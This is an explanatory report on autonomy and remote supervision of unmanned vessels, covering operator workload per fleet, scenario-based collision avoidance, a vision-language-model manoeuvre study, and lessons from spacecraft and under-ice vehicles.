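Companies want to share operators between vessels partly to save money. One company told Man and Persson that its business depended largely on reducing crew costs, which it put at 50 to 60% of operating costs on short routes. There may also be too few qualified people. SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* cites a 2021 industry forecast of a shortage of about 89,000 officers by 2026. Remote operation companies argue that a capable vessel rarely needs help, so one person can look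 after several.

Suppose each vessel calls for help once every 10 hours and each call takes 6 minutes. Ten vessels would make an average of one call an hour, keeping the operator busy 10% of the time. Thirty vessels would make three calls an hour and keep the operator busy 30% of the time, which still seems to leave plenty of spare time.

But a call can come in while the operator is still handling another. If calls come at random, the operator will be busy for about 10% of calls from a fleet of ten vessels and about 30% from a fleet of thirty. In the head-on encounter, an operator as quick as the average captain had 5.1 minutes to spare. With ten vessels, about one call in 50 would have to wait longer than that, which would happen roughly every two days if the fleet sailed continuously. With thirty vessels, it would be about one call in ten, or seven a day.

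Most calls will be less urgent than a head-on encounter, and an operator who can put a routine call aside will reach the urgent ones sooner. Sharing vessels among operators helps even more. Two operators sharing twenty vessels each have as much work as one operator with ten, but both would be busy for only about 2% of calls, compared with 10% for an operator working alone. This is the strongest argument for staffing a control centre with a team instead of giving each group of ships its own operator. SINTEF describes a similar arrangement, in which a second crew ashore takes over if several ships have problems at once.

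The calculation also assumes that vessels need help independently of each other. If five of the ten need help at once because of fog, a single operator will reach the last one after 24 minutes, even though the average workload is still 10%. A serious emergency can also last far longer than 6 minutes. Fabricius, Sjöblom and Nilsson observed an exercise on an unmanned passenger ferry in which someone fell overboard, a fire broke out, passengers had to evacuate and the ferry lost its link to shore. The professional rescuers and the people playing the operator and passengers had trouble coordinating, communicating and getting a clear picture of events. An operator dealing with that ferry would have had no attention left for nine other vessels.

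A waiting colleague also may not know the vessel that needs help. At one centre Man and Persson visited, a backup operator watches the rest of the fleet whenever a critical event occupies the first operator, but participants thought this arrangement could fail with larger fleets. They also worried about carryover errors, in which an operator mistakenly applies what is true of one vessel to another. An operator who has just handled a ferry with a full battery might assume that the next one also has enough power to wait outside the harbour. Every switch between vessels therefore adds time to the third step of an intervention, or a risk that the operator will misunderstand the situation.

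Experiments so far suggest that supervising even three vessels is harder than supervising one. Arholm gave 13 participants one, three or six simulated vessels to supervise. Those with three or six felt less aware of the situation and reported a higher workload than those with one. The participants used the first version of a control system, so a better design might have reduced the difference, and with so few people in each group, chance could have affected it too. Veitch and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence because it found that people with three vessels performed worse than people with one.

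*FleetScape* (2026) reports a similar pattern among drone pilots, who supervised fleets of three sizes on a three-dimensional display. As the fleet grew, their average workload rating rose from 4.17 to 5.83 and then 6.33, and they felt less aware of the situation. Individual ratings varied widely, and drones behave differently from ships, but the pilots found larger fleets harder to supervise even with an interface designed for the task.

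None of these experiments establishes how many vessels one person can safely supervise. The European project MUNIN proposed six, with the operator looking closely at each ship for 5 minutes and then watching them all for 30. Each ship would get 5 minutes of close attention an hour, and at 15 knots it would travel almost 14 nautical miles between close looks. Arholm points out that the project's report did not explain how this proposal was tested and marked the results as inconclusive. A ferry company in Man and Persson's study planned more cautiously, assigning two navigators and an engineer to four to six vessels.

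The most advanced commercial trial has also expanded gradually. In July 2025, Massterly, a joint venture of Kongsberg Maritime and the shipping group Wilhelmsen, received approval to monitor one ship's engineering from shore. It moved to two ships per operator in October and began a trial with three in February 2026, according to WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. The three ships, the container vessel *Yara Birkeland* and the ferries *Marit* and *Therese*, still had bridge crews aboard. Kenneth Vestly, the technician ashore on the first three-ship shift, said that talking to these crews made the arrangement work.

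The trial is therefore good evidence that one engineer can help look after three crewed ships, but not that one navigator can help look after three unmanned ones. A developing engine fault may leave the engineer time to consult the bridge, and someone aboard can go and look. A navigator in a close encounter may have no time to consult anyone and no one to ask.

Until someone has tested navigation in this way, a company could vary the number of vessels per operator according to the waters they are in. A vessel entering a busy harbour might have an operator to itself, while several on the open sea share one. The company would need to plan for the busiest hour, because an average workload of 10% can include an hour when five vessels need help at once. Adding vessels to keep a bored operator alert would make such hours worse. However many operators are on duty, a vessel that calls for help may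 sometimes wait several minutes for an answer, and its software has to keep it and the people around it out of danger until then.

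## What the onboard system can decide at sea

Until someone ashore answers, the software aboard chooses the course and speed. Passing other ships at a safe distance is mostly geometry, which software can work out in a fraction of a second. The software is much less reliable when the right action depends on what an object means, such as a flag that warns of divers.

### From the sensors to the rudder

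The software on an unmanned vessel is usually a chain of separate programs that starts with sensor data. Radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detect nearby objects. A receiver picks up signals from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which larger ships broadcast their position by radio. A tracking program combines all this into a list of objects, each with a position, course and speed. The program may be late to add a small boat without AIS, or may drop it from the list when waves hide it.

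A route planner supplies a speed and the intended path as a series of points. The collision-avoidance program compares that path with the list of objects and changes the course or speed if necessary, and the autopilot turns the result into rudder and engine commands. Another program, the executive, switches the vessel between tasks such as following the route, docking and entering a fallback state.

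*Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection* (Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro, 2016) describes a collision-avoidance program that sends the autopilot only an engine command and a course offset, such as 30 degrees to the right of the planned course. When the offset returns to zero, the ship rejoins its route without any new planning. Engineers can therefore add the program to an existing ship quite easily. But a program with only these two outputs cannot choose another port or go to a rescue. A person or the executive must make those choices, and the executive can only switch to tasks that engineers have already given it.

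### Choosing a manoeuvre by simulation

Johansen and colleagues' method, now usually called scenario-based collision avoidance, works like this:

1. Predict where each tracked object will go. The simplest prediction is a straight line at its present speed.
2. List the manoeuvres the ship could make. The minimum list has 13 course offsets, from 90 degrees left to 90 degrees right in steps of 15, and four engine commands: keep speed, slow ahead, stop and full reverse. That gives 13 × 4 = 52 combinations, one of which is to carry on as planned.
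3. Simulate each one with a model of the ship that includes wind, current and the slow response of the rudder and engine.
4. Score each result for collision risk, breaches of the COLREGs and the effort of the manoeuvre.
5. Send the manoeuvre with the lowest score to the autopilot.
6. Start again with fresh measurements, for example every five seconds.

The collision risk at each moment of a simulation depends on how close the other vessel comes and how soon. With the values Johansen and colleagues call typical, it is

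R = (1 / t) × (d_safe / d)⁴

Here t is the time from now in seconds, d is the predicted distance, and d_safe is the distance the engineers consider safe. Beyond d_safe the risk counts as zero. Suppose d_safe is 1,000 metres. A manoeuvre that brings the ships within 500 metres of each other in five minutes has a risk of 16 / 300 = 0.053. Passing at 800 metres instead reduces the risk to 0.008. Passing at 500 metres in ten minutes rather than five only halves the original risk, to 0.027, so the formula gives distance much more weight than time.

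The program multiplies this risk by the severity of a collision, which grows with the square of the speed at which the ships would meet. A head-on collision at a combined 30 knots is rated 36 times as severe as a bump at 5 knots. The program then adds a penalty for breaking a rule and a smaller one for a large change of course or speed.

Because the list is finite, the program always finishes after a known number of simulations and finds the manoeuvre with the lowest score. It cannot choose a manoeuvre that isn't on the list, such as a right turn now followed by a left turn in three minutes. Allowing one change of manoeuvre partway through raises the number of combinations to 52 × 52 = 2,704. The program picks a manoeuvre even when every option leads to a collision. That is useful in an emergency, but the operator won't know that the best option was a bad one unless the software also reports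 its score.

Computing time rarely limits what the onboard system can decide. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) calculates the manoeuvre directly instead of picking it from a list. In a simulated encounter with several vessels near shallow water, each calculation took 0.65 milliseconds on average and at most about 6 milliseconds. By comparison, the captains in Wróbel and colleagues' survey needed minutes just to understand an emergency.

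*Autonomous Maritime Collision Avoidance* reports North Sea trials of a closely related method, which also predicts collision risk and rule breaches and chooses the best manoeuvre. Some of the other vessels obeyed the COLREGs, while others made the situation more dangerous. The system found safe solutions, and in most cases it behaved much as an experienced mariner would expect. However, the trials used AIS data for the other vessels, so the system did not have to detect them with its own radar and cameras, as it might need to with a drifting boat that carries no AIS.

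### Where the collision rules need judgement

The COLREGs were written for people and contain few numbers. Benjamin, Leonard and colleagues (2006) observed that the rules depend heavily on common sense, both in deciding which rule applies and in carrying it out, especially when several apply at once.

When two ships approach each other nearly head-on, both must turn right if the encounter counts as head-on, but if it counts as a crossing, only one must give way and the other should keep its course. Johansen and colleagues call it head-on when the two courses are within 22.5 degrees of exactly opposite, so at 22 degrees both ships have to turn and at 23 only one does. The rules tell an officer who is unsure to treat the encounter as head-on. Software with a sharp limit at 22.5 degrees never applies that rule, because it classifies every encounter as one or the other, even when the other ship's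 course is uncertain by several degrees.

Rule 2 is harder to turn into code. Its first part makes owners, masters and crews answerable for neglecting any precaution that good seamanship or the special circumstances require, even if no other rule mentions it. Its second part permits departing from the rules in immediate danger, depending on special circumstances such as the limitations of the vessels involved. A program can check a bearing against a limit, but it has no similar test for whether circumstances are special.

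An encounter between three ships shows the difficulty. An unmanned ship is heading north. Ship A approaches from its right, heading west, and ship B from its left, heading east. All three are making 15 knots and are two nautical miles from the same point, which they will reach together in eight minutes if nobody acts. The COLREGs set out duties for each pair:

| Pair | Duty under the rules |
|---|---|
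| Unmanned ship and A | The unmanned ship gives way; A keeps its course and speed |
| Unmanned ship and B | B gives way; the unmanned ship keeps its course and speed |
| A and B | Both turn right |

The unmanned ship cannot give way to A and also keep its course and speed for B. Ship A has a conflict too, because it should keep its course for the unmanned ship but turn right for B. If all three turn 90 degrees to the right at once, none of them gets closer to the others. Good officers might well do something like this, although two of the ships would depart from a duty to keep their course.

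Suppose the unmanned ship stops instead, to let A pass. If its software assumes that the others will continue in a straight line, it predicts that both will pass safely, two miles ahead. But B expects the unmanned ship to keep moving. If B turns 45 degrees right to pass behind it, B's new course runs through the spot where the unmanned ship has stopped. The software would notice the turn within seconds and B would need about 11 minutes to arrive, so there is time to avoid a collision, but each ship could keep reacting to the other's last move. An officer could call B on the radio and agree on a plan.

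The software can allow for this by also simulating other behaviour. If A and B may each continue or turn right, there are four possible futures, and testing 52 manoeuvres requires 208 simulations. This is easy for two ships, but the number doubles with each additional ship. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019) includes a simulated encounter in which a vessel meets one ship head-on, has to give way to another and should keep its course for a third. All three other ships follow the rules, which makes the encounter easier than one in which a crew facing conflicting duties picks its own solution.

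When the other ship fails to give way and a fishing boat lies close on the right, the choice is about whose safety to risk. Scenario-based software can make that choice because Johansen and colleagues' severity score includes a factor for each vessel that can depend on its type and size. If the factor is low for small boats, the software will accept more risk to the fishing boat to avoid the larger ship. An engineer who sets the factor months before the voyage has in effect made part of a high-level decision, perhaps without realising it.

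### When distance and speed are not enough

All of these calculations treat an object as a shape with a position and a speed. A tracking program may treat a diver's flag on a float as a buoy, which is safe to pass at 20 metres, but the flag means that people may be underwater anywhere around it. A burning boat has the same outline as one that isn't burning, but the fire endangers anyone who comes close, and the people aboard may need rescue. Engineers can train a camera system to recognise particular objects, but they would have to anticipate each one and collect enough pictures of it.

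Vision-language models, which are AI models trained on enormous numbers of pictures and texts, may help with this because they can describe scenes that nobody prepared them for. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, tested whether such a model could choose a short, cautious manoeuvre after an alert, before an operator takes over.

The system first marks the water in a camera picture. It then draws at most 15 short, straight paths that stay on the water and clear of its edges, numbers them, and adds the option of holding position. The model receives the numbered picture and replies with what it sees, why that matters, what to do and which number to choose. The model cannot create a new path or change the voyage. If it fails to reply in time, the vessel holds position, and an operator can take over with a joystick at any moment.

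The researchers collected 40 scenes from a five-metre research boat in a Norwegian harbour, ten each of diver's flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs. The flags and people were real, but the researchers used an AI image editor to add the fires and signs to real photographs. They tested ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, some with several settings for how long the model reasons before it answers, for a total of 21 versions.

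#### Describing the scene

The first test scored how well each model described the hazard, its implications and a sensible response, from 0 to 1. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.87 at both its highest and medium reasoning settings, taking 59 seconds at the highest and 30 at the medium. At the minimal setting it scored 0.83 in 7 seconds, and the older GPT-4.1 matched that score in under 6. The slower settings therefore raised GPT-5's score by only 0.04. Another copy of GPT-5 marked the answers against descriptions written by people. It was not told which company's model it was marking, but it may still have given higher marks to answers worded like its own.

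Scores varied widely between hazards, which the averages don't show. Nearly every model recognised the fires, but even the best model scored only 0.62 on diver's flags. Christensen and colleagues found that the worst quarter of all answers included 64% of those about diver's flags and 30% of those about people in the water, but only 1% of those about fires. The models often mistook a flag or a distant swimmer for a buoy. Some still gave sensible general advice, such as to slow down and keep clear, so an operator who read only the advice might not notice that the model had missed the swimmer.

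#### Choosing the manoeuvre

For the second test, at least 11 people looked at each picture and marked the paths they found acceptable. A path counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them marked it. GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting did best, picking an acceptable option in 68% of the scenes (95% interval 52 to 80%) and taking about 16 seconds. Always holding position would have been acceptable in 45% of the scenes, and always taking the path furthest to starboard, the ship's right, in 50%.

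Those intervals overlap, and the best of 21 versions on a given set of scenes probably leads partly by luck. Only six of the 21 did better than always keeping to starboard. The wording of the instructions also mattered, as the best version scored 59% and 70% with two other wordings.

The results for each kind of scene are more informative. The table gives the number of acceptable choices out of ten.

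| Scene | GPT-5, low setting | Hold position | Keep to starboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Warning sign | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Diver's flag | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Person in the water | 5 | 4 | 7 |

Neither fixed rule works in every scene. Holding position was almost never acceptable near a diver's flag, and keeping to starboard was almost never acceptable when there was a warning sign. The argument for using these models is that a system that recognises the scene could in principle choose the right response each time. But GPT-5 did better than the starboard rule only in the artificially edited scenes. In the real scenes, with people in or possibly under the water, the starboard rule did slightly better. Ten scenes of each kind are too few for a firm conclusion, and even when people found keeping to starboard acceptable, they seldom thought it was the best option.

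The models were also better at describing a scene than at acting on it. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 for understanding, but its choices were acceptable no more often than holding position would have been. GPT-5 at its highest setting gave some of the best descriptions but made an acceptable choice in only 55% of scenes, fewer than at its low setting. A good written explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model chose a good path.

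The researchers then simulated the boat following each choice at one knot in the ten fire scenes. After a minute, GPT-5's choices had taken the boat an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire. Holding the original course brought it 4.3 metres closer, and keeping to starboard 2.9 metres closer. The results of GPT-5's choices varied widely, from almost 20 metres further away in one scene to barely any change in others.

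#### In the harbour

Christensen and colleagues also ran the system five times on the real boat, near a diver's flag, with a person raising each alert by hand. GPT-5 at its medium setting took about 30 seconds to choose a path. The boat began to follow it, and then an operator ashore took over and steered the boat safely to a dock. Several operators were unsure whether the boat was already acting or only suggesting what to do. The runs show that the parts work together, but not much about how often the system would choose well.

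In 30 seconds, a boat moving at one knot covers about 15 metres. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers 230, and in the encounter with the fishing boat the delay could use up a quarter to half of the available time. Holding position as a fallback is also easier for the research boat, because its four thrusters can point in any direction. An ordinary cargo ship needs a long distance to stop and cannot easily hold position in wind.

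To raise alerts automatically, the researchers tried a method that turns each picture into a sentence and compares it with descriptions of 1,000 normal scenes. It caught all ten artificial hazards and wrongly flagged about 4% of normal pictures. The method can check a picture every one or two seconds, so if each picture had an independent 4% chance of being wrongly flagged, one vessel would raise between 72 and 144 false alerts an hour. Consecutive pictures look alike, so the false alerts would come in clusters and an operator could dismiss many of them together. Even so, an operator with ten vessels could not deal with anything near that many alerts from each.

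The models also ran on their developers' computers, which the system reached over the internet. A vessel that lost its link would therefore lose the models' judgement when nobody ashore could replace it, and would hold position. Christensen and colleagues suggest smaller models that could run on board. The newest models they tested date from 2025, so later ones may recognise more flags and answer sooner, but a smaller onboard model may lose some of that improvement.

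In this experiment, the boat could only follow a short path or stay put. Even a perfect score would show only that it behaves sensibly near a swimmer for a minute or so. The experiment did not cover whether the boat should radio for help, or abandon its task and rescue the swimmer.

### Experience at sea

Ships that have sailed long distances without people rely on the conventional chain of programs. The best-known example is the USX-1 Defiant, which the American defence research agency DARPA commissioned to find out how well a ship can work when it is designed never to carry people. It is 55 metres long and has no cabins or passageways. According to Naval Technology, MarineAI supplied the software for awareness of the surroundings, routing and obstacle avoidance, and another company supplied the machinery controls.

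DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, a running log of the trials, describes Defiant, a ship designed to operate for up to a year without human intervention. In September 2025, Defiant sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles from Washington state to Port Hueneme in California in five days, averaging just over 9 knots. There it entered and left the harbour and docked several times under its own control. It also practised refuelling at sea with nobody aboard, using water instead of fuel. By the end of the month it had covered another 1,000 nautical miles of open ocean autonomously and reached Long Beach.

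These voyages are good evidence that the ship can follow a route and keep its machinery running for days, but weaker evidence about its judgement. The open ocean has little traffic, and DARPA gives the distance but not the number of close encounters or interventions from shore. A month of trials is also far too short to confirm a claim about a year.

Engineers then spent the winter making the ship more reliable, and it returned to the water in February 2026. By late March it was testing improved software in what DARPA called final acceptance trials for perception, navigation and machinery control (*System Improvements Testing Underway*, 2026). In May, the Navy's research office and DARPA selected Defiant as a candidate for testing a new type of generator (Marine Technology News, *Hyliion USX-1 Defiant USV Chosen as Launch Platform*, 2026).

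Seapower Magazine's *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the boatbuilder Arc announced a contract to supply Defiant with an electrical system that detects faults and recovers from them without a technician. Arc's press release gives the ship's endurance without people as up to 90 days, a quarter of DARPA's figure. Both figures describe the design, and the published trials fall far short of either. DARPA planned to hand Defiant to the Navy after the demonstration at sea, but in November Arc still described the ship as a technology demonstrator and expected to advise DARPA during the installation.

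Smaller naval craft have had more trouble. In July 2025, during a US Navy test off California, one unmanned boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat hit the right side of the stalled one, flew over its deck and crashed back into the water. Jeans, who obtained videos of the collision for Reuters, reported that two rival manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea, had made the boats. A few weeks earlier, in another test, a BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, but rescuers recovered him.

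The causes are only partly known. One person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including communication failures between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Navy and the two manufacturers declined to comment. The Pentagon unit that bought technology for the tests later paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels, but the Pentagon did not explain why. Jeans's report doesn't establish whether the second boat failed to detect the first, detected it and chose badly, or never received the right command.

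A stalled boat is one of the easiest obstacles for a collision-avoidance program because predicting its path takes no judgement. But the program can help only if the tracker has listed the boat and the autopilot carries out the command. On these vessels, different companies had supplied different parts of the system.

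## Vessels that cannot be steered from home

When a surface vessel is in difficulty, operators on shore can usually respond within minutes. A probe near Pluto gets a reply from Earth nine hours after it sends a message, and a vehicle deep under an ice shelf gets none until it comes out. The people who build such craft therefore have to settle beforehand which decisions the onboard software may make. Several teams have published detailed accounts of how this worked.

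### Goals instead of commands

A spacecraft normally follows a command sequence, a list of timed instructions that engineers on Earth write, check against every constraint they know of and send up. In May 1999, NASA tried a different method on Deep Space 1, a probe launched the previous October to test new technology. Operators gave the onboard software, Remote Agent, goals for a given period, and the software worked out the commands. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, explain that operators don't know the exact conditions on a distant spacecraft, so they are badly placed to say what it should do at each moment.

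Remote Agent had three main parts:

- **The planner** took the goals and the expected state of the spacecraft and produced a timetable of activities. If there wasn't time for all the goals, it could drop the less important ones, such as photographs of some of the asteroids on its list.
- **The executive** broke each activity down into commands, sent them and checked the results. When a step failed, it could try another method or ask for a repair. If it couldn't save the plan, it abandoned it, tried to put the spacecraft into a safe state and requested a new plan.
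- **The diagnosis module** contained a model of how the spacecraft's parts behave. From the commands sent and the readings that came back, it worked out what had probably failed and recommended one recovery action.

In one test, engineers made a camera switch appear to be stuck. The plan failed because it required the camera to be off. The planner, rather than anyone on Earth, then wrote a second plan that left the camera on.

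Operators might similarly tell a survey ship to inspect three stretches of pipeline by Thursday and return with a fifth of its fuel left. If bad weather made this impossible, the software could skip the least important stretch. This would be a high-level decision because it changes the voyage, but the software would be applying priorities that people had given it.

The operators could also delegate in stages. *Remote Agent Experiment Validation* describes software that can work at different levels of autonomy. The team had planned to begin with a 12-hour run in which people on the ground wrote the plan and the software only carried it out. But an unrelated fault on the spacecraft used up much of the experiment's scheduled time, and the team went straight to a two-day run that included onboard planning.

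While preparing for that run, the team found that the planner sometimes reached its time limit before finding a workable timetable. The testers had assumed that the spacecraft would need at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took over an hour. Shortening the experiment from six days to two also removed the slack between activities. After the team redesigned the run to avoid the worst conflicts, tests suggested that the planner would still fail at about 0.5% of possible start times. A ship's planner could have the same weakness, and it would be most likely to run out of time when a fault or a storm had left few workable options.

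### The fault that testing missed

Remote Agent took control on Monday 17 May. About 20 hours later, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine on schedule. The spacecraft was healthy and in no apparent danger. The team sent individual commands to find out more, then stopped the experiment with about 70% of its objectives complete.

By late afternoon they had found the cause. Two parts of the executive ran at the same time and exchanged signals. If the signals came in one particular order, each part waited for something only the other could send, which programmers call a deadlock. This had never occurred in thousands of similar exchanges on the ground. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues add in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that more than 300 hours of testing on a copy of the flight system had not revealed it either.

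Havelund and colleagues had found the same kind of error in another part of the executive two years earlier. A monitoring program there checked whether anything had changed on the spacecraft and, if not, slept until the next signal. It missed any change that came after the check but before it fell asleep. Ordinary tests rarely produce a change in such a short gap. The researchers found the error with a model checker, which goes through every possible order of events in a simplified version of a program. They had not used the model checker on the part that failed in flight.

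The team quickly wrote a fix, but the project decided not to send it because there had been too little time to test it. The fault seemed very unlikely to recur in a short run, and a hurried fix might introduce another. The team instead designed a six-hour run, tested it overnight and prepared a procedure in case the software stopped again. In *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, a statement from JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, a Remote Agent developer credited the software with listing possible causes of its own fault.

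The second run, on Friday, also had a problem. Other software failed to confirm a change in the ion engine, so Remote Agent correctly aborted the engine's startup. Remote Agent's record of the spacecraft's state was then wrong, but the error was harmless and the run finished.

Nayak and colleagues, who built the software, report that it met 100% of its objectives. Each objective was to show that a particular function worked, such as planning on board or recovering from a simulated failure, so the software could meet them all despite the halt on the second day. The experiment is good evidence that software can turn goals into actions and repair a plan, but weak evidence that people can leave it alone for long, because they had to step in within a day.

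They could do so safely because the project had insisted on a simple way to switch Remote Agent off. One command, from either the ground or the spacecraft's separate fault protection, would disable it completely. The spacecraft also had nothing nearby to hit, whereas a ship whose software stopped responding with the engines running ahead could go aground before anyone ashore understood why.

### When waiting for Earth would lose the mission

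When a spacecraft has a serious fault, it usually enters safe mode, in which it stops its work, tries to keep itself in good condition and waits for instructions. Safe mode is a fallback state like a ship's, and it suits a craft that can drift for days without meeting anything.

*The New Horizons Spacecraft* (Fountain, Kusnierkiewicz and colleagues, 2007) describes two safe modes for New Horizons, the first probe to visit Pluto. In the first, the craft spins for stability, points its antenna at Earth and sends data at 10 bits per second. If that contact fails, perhaps because the craft has lost track of where Earth is, it turns as a last resort towards the Sun, which it can still find, and sends a tone that means a critical fault.

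During New Horizons' nine-year journey to Pluto, waiting for the team on Earth to fix a fault did little harm. A delay at Pluto could have ruined the mission, because the spacecraft would fly past once and could not stop or come back. According to Bowman (2023), in *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning*, the team expected to need about four days to recover from a fault it had never seen before.

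The engineers therefore replaced safe mode for the nine days around the flyby with what they called encounter mode, in which the software would try to correct a fault and return to the command sequence without waiting for Earth. Lakdawalla (2015), in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*, reported from a NASA briefing that a restart would take about seven minutes. Planners repeated every observation needed for the mission's most important results and spaced these observations seven minutes apart, so that a restart during one would not also spoil the next.

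The team chose the starting date by working backwards from the closest approach. Most of the essential observations began three days before it, and the team allowed four more days for recovery, so the sequence started seven days before the closest approach, on 7 July 2015. If a fault put the craft into safe mode just before the sequence started, the team could still repair it in time for those observations.

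They needed that margin on 4 July, when the main computer overloaded because it was compressing old data while storing the commands for the flyby. The fault-protection software stopped receiving the regular signal that showed the computer was working, so it switched to the backup computer. Encounter mode had not begun, so the craft went into safe mode, and the team on Earth lost contact for 77 minutes.

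The team had time for four exchanges with the craft before the flyby sequence was due to start. It used three for the recovery and kept one in reserve, and the sequence began on time. New Horizons lost 30 of the 496 observations planned from 4 July to the end of the close approach, but none of the 30 was essential.

NASA blamed a timing flaw in the commands and found no fault in the hardware or software. As on Deep Space 1, each activity worked by itself, and the trouble arose when two ran at the same time. Rogers and Flanigan describe in *New Horizons Encounter Rehearsal Planning and Execution* how engineers rehearsed the encounter on the spacecraft in 2012 and 2013. The overload occurred during preparations for the flyby, before the rehearsed sequence began.

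People on Earth still made the decisions that could wait. On 2 July, after a last search for debris near Pluto, they chose the normal sequence over one that would use the antenna as a shield for four hours. From 7 to 12 July, they studied new pictures every day to decide whether to shift the timing of the observations, and left it unchanged. The craft then sent home a sample of its best data in case it did not survive, before going out of contact for almost 22 hours while it observed Pluto.

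Encounter mode gave the software more authority but hardly any more judgement. People had already decided that, for nine days, collecting data mattered more than stopping after a fault, and the software applied that decision when they could not.

### DART's last four hours

DART could not do its job by following a fixed list of commands. NASA built the probe to crash into an asteroid and change the asteroid's orbit, as a test of how to protect Earth. Its target, Dimorphos, is about 150 metres across and circles a larger asteroid, Didymos. Before the impact, Rehm wrote in the article *SMART Nav* that it would take a minute and a half to send DART a command and learn that the probe had carried it out. At its final speed of 6.1 kilometres a second, DART would travel about 550 kilometres in that time.

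*Successful kinetic impact into an asteroid for planetary defence* (Daly, Ernst and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the approach of 26 September 2022. The table gives the times from that paper, plus Rehm's time for the last chance to intervene.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 h 5 min | Onboard navigation took over from the team on the ground |
| 73 min | The software first detected Dimorphos |
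| 50 min | It began to steer towards Dimorphos |
| About 30 min | The team lost its last chance to take back control |
| 2.5 min | The software stopped steering so that the final pictures would be sharp |
| 0 | DART hit Dimorphos about 25 metres from its centre |

About once a second, the software searched the camera image for bright patches, found the middle of each and selected the smaller of the two asteroids. It predicted where that asteroid would be relative to DART's path, then calculated whether a correction was worth the fuel.

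Early in DART's approach, Dimorphos was too faint to pick out, so the designers had programmed the software to head for Didymos, the larger asteroid, until it could reliably detect Dimorphos. Chen, Jensenius and colleagues report in *NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) SMART Nav* that DART made no manoeuvre before the software had locked on to Dimorphos, as happened in about 14% of their simulations. DART then manoeuvred for 28 minutes and 48 seconds in total, including a first burn of more than 10 minutes.

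The main danger was that the software would choose the wrong patch of light. Rehm reports that a shadow across Didymos could make it look like two objects, and that an undiscovered third asteroid might have confused the software. Nobody knew what Dimorphos looked like, so the engineers simulated asteroids shaped like potatoes, dog bones and a rubber duck. They simulated the last four hours between 10,000 and 20,000 times. *SMART Nav* (Chen, Jensenius and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team also tested parts of the system in flight and used each result to correct the simulation.

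For most of those four hours, DART was under remote supervision. During the last half hour, the team could only watch.

People chose Dimorphos as DART's target, and the software then identified it so that the spacecraft could hit it. BAE Systems reserved a similar decision for an operator in its trial with an armed boat. A mistake by DART could only have wasted the mission, whereas an armed vessel that picked the wrong object in its camera image could kill someone.

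### Continue, turn back or abort under ice

A craft under an ice shelf is even harder to help, though it is close to home. In January 2009, British and American scientists sent Autosub3, a seven-metre underwater vehicle with no cable or pilot, beneath the floating part of Antarctica's Pine Island Glacier. The Engineer's *Robo-sub surveys glacier* describes how it had to avoid the jagged ice above and an unmapped seabed below, then return to an agreed meeting point.

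*Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Exploration of the Ocean Cavity* reports runs totalling 510 kilometres and 94 hours under the ice. Each run began with five hours in open water, where the team could follow the vehicle's progress and send a signal to abort. A risk model helped them decide how far to monitor it before letting it go under the ice. After that, the vehicle made any remaining decisions itself.

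A vehicle in that position has three broad choices, and each is riskier than it would be in open water.

Continuing collects more data but uses energy and takes the vehicle further from the exit. Turning back is a sensible response to many faults if the vehicle starts early enough. Autosub3 averaged about 5.4 kilometres an hour, so a return from 60 kilometres inside would take roughly 11 hours. A simple rule would be to turn back when the remaining energy is just enough for the return plus a margin for currents and detours around unmapped ice.

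Aborting a mission is harder under an ice shelf than in open water. In open water, a vehicle can stop work and float to the surface for a ship to collect, but under a shelf it would float up against the ice. According to *Exploring beneath the PIG Ice Shelf with the Autosub3 AUV* (2009), any significant technical failure 60 kilometres inside would have meant losing a vehicle worth several million euros. A vehicle with a fault may therefore have to keep moving until it is outside, where it can safely stop.

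Autosub3 was nearly lost. The Antarctic Sun's *Pine Island cruise* (2009) reports that the team believed the vehicle had risen into a crevasse in the underside of the ice. It had to dive more than 100 metres to find a way out, then travelled 55 kilometres to meet the ship with a damaged nose. Nobody saw this happen, and the team could not be certain how big the crevasse was.

Autosub3's predecessor disappeared under Antarctica's Fimbul Ice Shelf in 2005, and another vehicle, Ran, was lost under an Antarctic ice shelf in 2024. Autosub3's return doesn't show that it had better software, because it might also have been lost if the crevasse had been a slightly different shape. Engineers could study the data and damage Autosub3 brought back, but any records stored only on board the other two vehicles were lost with them. Those records might have shown whether the software made a bad choice, or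 whether a part failed and left it with no good option.

### What carries over to ships

Giving a ship goals suits a weak communications link because the message is short and remains useful for hours. The mission messages that Hagaseth and colleagues tried on a small craft in Trondheim work in a similar way. But how well this works depends on the priorities that come with the goals. Remote Agent could drop an asteroid photograph because people had ranked the photographs. A shipping company would have to rank a delivery deadline against stopping for a drifting boat just as clearly.

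A ship can have different fallback states for different parts of a voyage, as New Horizons did. Stopping after a fault may be sensible in open water but dangerous in a narrow channel, where the ship might do better to continue until it is out of the channel. The ship's owner can also copy how the New Horizons team chose its starting date. If the ship will enter the channel at 14:00 and people ashore need 40 minutes to sort out an unfamiliar fault, the ship should finish checking its systems by 13:20, while it can still wait outside. Autosub3 spent five hours in open water for much the same purpose.

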